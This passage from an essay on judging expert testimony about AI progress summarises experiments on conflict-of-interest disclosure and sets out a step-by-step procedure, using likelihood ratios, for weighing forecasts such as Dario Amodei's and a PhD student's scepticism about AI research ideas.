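| Adviser's advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Average size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

With disclosure, advisers raised their advice by another $4. Estimators discounted the advice by only about $2.50 more than before, and this change could have been due to chance. Their errors grew, and they earned less. Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers may have exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and that others may have felt less guilty about misleading someone who had been warned.

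Cain acknowledges a flaw in the coin experiment. People tend to undervalue jars of coins, so inflated advice sometimes brought estimators closer to the truth. This is probably why estimators whose advisers had an undisclosed conflict did no worse than those who got honest advice. A second experiment therefore asked 261 people about the prices of four Pittsburgh houses that had sold for between $175,000 and about $200,000. Honest advisers suggested about $204,000 on average, advisers with a hidden conflict $236,000, and advisers who had to write out a disclosure by hand $255,000. Each pair worked together for four rounds, and the pattern appeared in every round, so the prospect of meeting again didn't stop the exaggeration.

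A warning may also fail to undo the effect of a number someone has already seen. In another experiment, which Cain describes briefly, 112 students estimated the population of the United States and other quantities after seeing a suggested value that was 50% too high or too low. Their answers moved towards the suggested value, and telling them that it came from someone trying to push their answer up made no significant difference.

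Nobody has run these experiments with AI forecasters, who have public reputations and aren't playing for a few dollars. But the results give some reason to doubt that a disclosure such as "the author holds shares in OpenAI" protects readers. A reader would be safer writing down her own estimate before she sees the author's, then choosing a likelihood ratio and calculating her updated estimate.

Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict of interest. In three experiments by Sah and Loewenstein, advisers who could turn down a conflict often did so if they would otherwise have had to disclose it. Similarly, an evaluator who must publish a list of funders might refuse a developer's money, which would help readers more than a disclosure would.

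### A procedure for readers

Goldman's five sources of evidence all apply here, but readers can save work by checking them in an order that allows stopping early.

1. Identify the exact claim, including the kind of system, the standard of success and any date. Separate what the speaker has observed from what the speaker predicts, and note how likely the claim seemed beforehand.
2. Look for direct evidence, such as a public test, a rerun or a released model. If it is good and the reader can judge it, the remaining steps hardly matter.
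3. Match the speaker's expertise to the claim. Skill at training models supports a claim about why a training run failed much better than a claim about employment in 2035.
4. Check access. Ask whether the speaker has seen something that others haven't, and whether that evidence would still be new today.
5. Check interests by asking how likely the speaker would have been to say the same thing if it were false. This gives the bottom half of the likelihood ratio.
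6. Count independent sources. Treat people who share an employer, a data set or a method as a few witnesses at most.

### A forecast from Anthropic's chief executive

In January 2025, Dario Amodei forecast that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The deadline is clearly the end of 2027, but it is unclear whether "almost all things" includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing. A reader should decide this first, because including physical work makes the forecast much harder to fulfil.

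No test can settle the forecast before its date, but the models released since January 2025 are better evidence than anything Amodei said then. One built and shipped an iPhone app by itself, while another wrote two research papers that expert graders rejected. Results like these give readers most of what they need to judge the forecast without knowing who made it.

Amodei knows a great deal about how language models improve, but he has been less reliable on dates. His forecast that AI would be writing 90% of all code by September 2025 was almost certainly wrong. He had seen unreleased models in January 2025, but those models or their successors have since come out, so that advantage is mostly gone. He also had investors to persuade. If a chief executive in his position would make such a forecast 80% of the time when it was going to come true and 50% of the time when it wasn't, the likelihood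 ratio is 1.6. A reader who started at 5% should move to about 8%.

Elon Musk's similar forecasts should add little to that. Both men lead companies that need capital and both watch the same trends, so a listener could have predicted much of their agreement.

### A PhD student's doubt

In Field and colleagues' interviews, a PhD student doubted that current language models could produce paradigm-shifting ideas. The student was talking about the models of 2025, not those of 2027. "Paradigm-shifting" is harder to define, and a sceptic could deny for years that any particular idea qualifies.

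There is little direct evidence. In the experiment with the two rejected papers, the agents gave up on reasonable ideas too soon. That fits the student's doubt, but the task was to write an ordinary conference paper, and the agents may have failed more from a lack of persistence than a lack of originality. If the Anthropic mathematician's claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis holds up and Claude supplied the main idea, the student's claim would be hard to defend for newer models, though it could still have been true of those from 2025.

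The student has the expertise to diagnose what models get wrong and had access to the same released models as everyone else. Doubt is respectable in universities, so an academic might well express it whether or not the limit is real. If 60% of academics would express it when the limit is real and 40% when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, close to Amodei's. A reader who gave the limit a 30% chance of being real should move to 39%. Other academics who say the same may have picked up the view from one another.

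Optimists and sceptics in the interviews often agreed on a weaker claim, that AI will have more trouble coming up with good research ideas than running experiments, so this claim has much better support. Company scientists who think their employers are close to automating research gain little by naming the part that will take longest, so their agreement is stronger evidence than another professor's.
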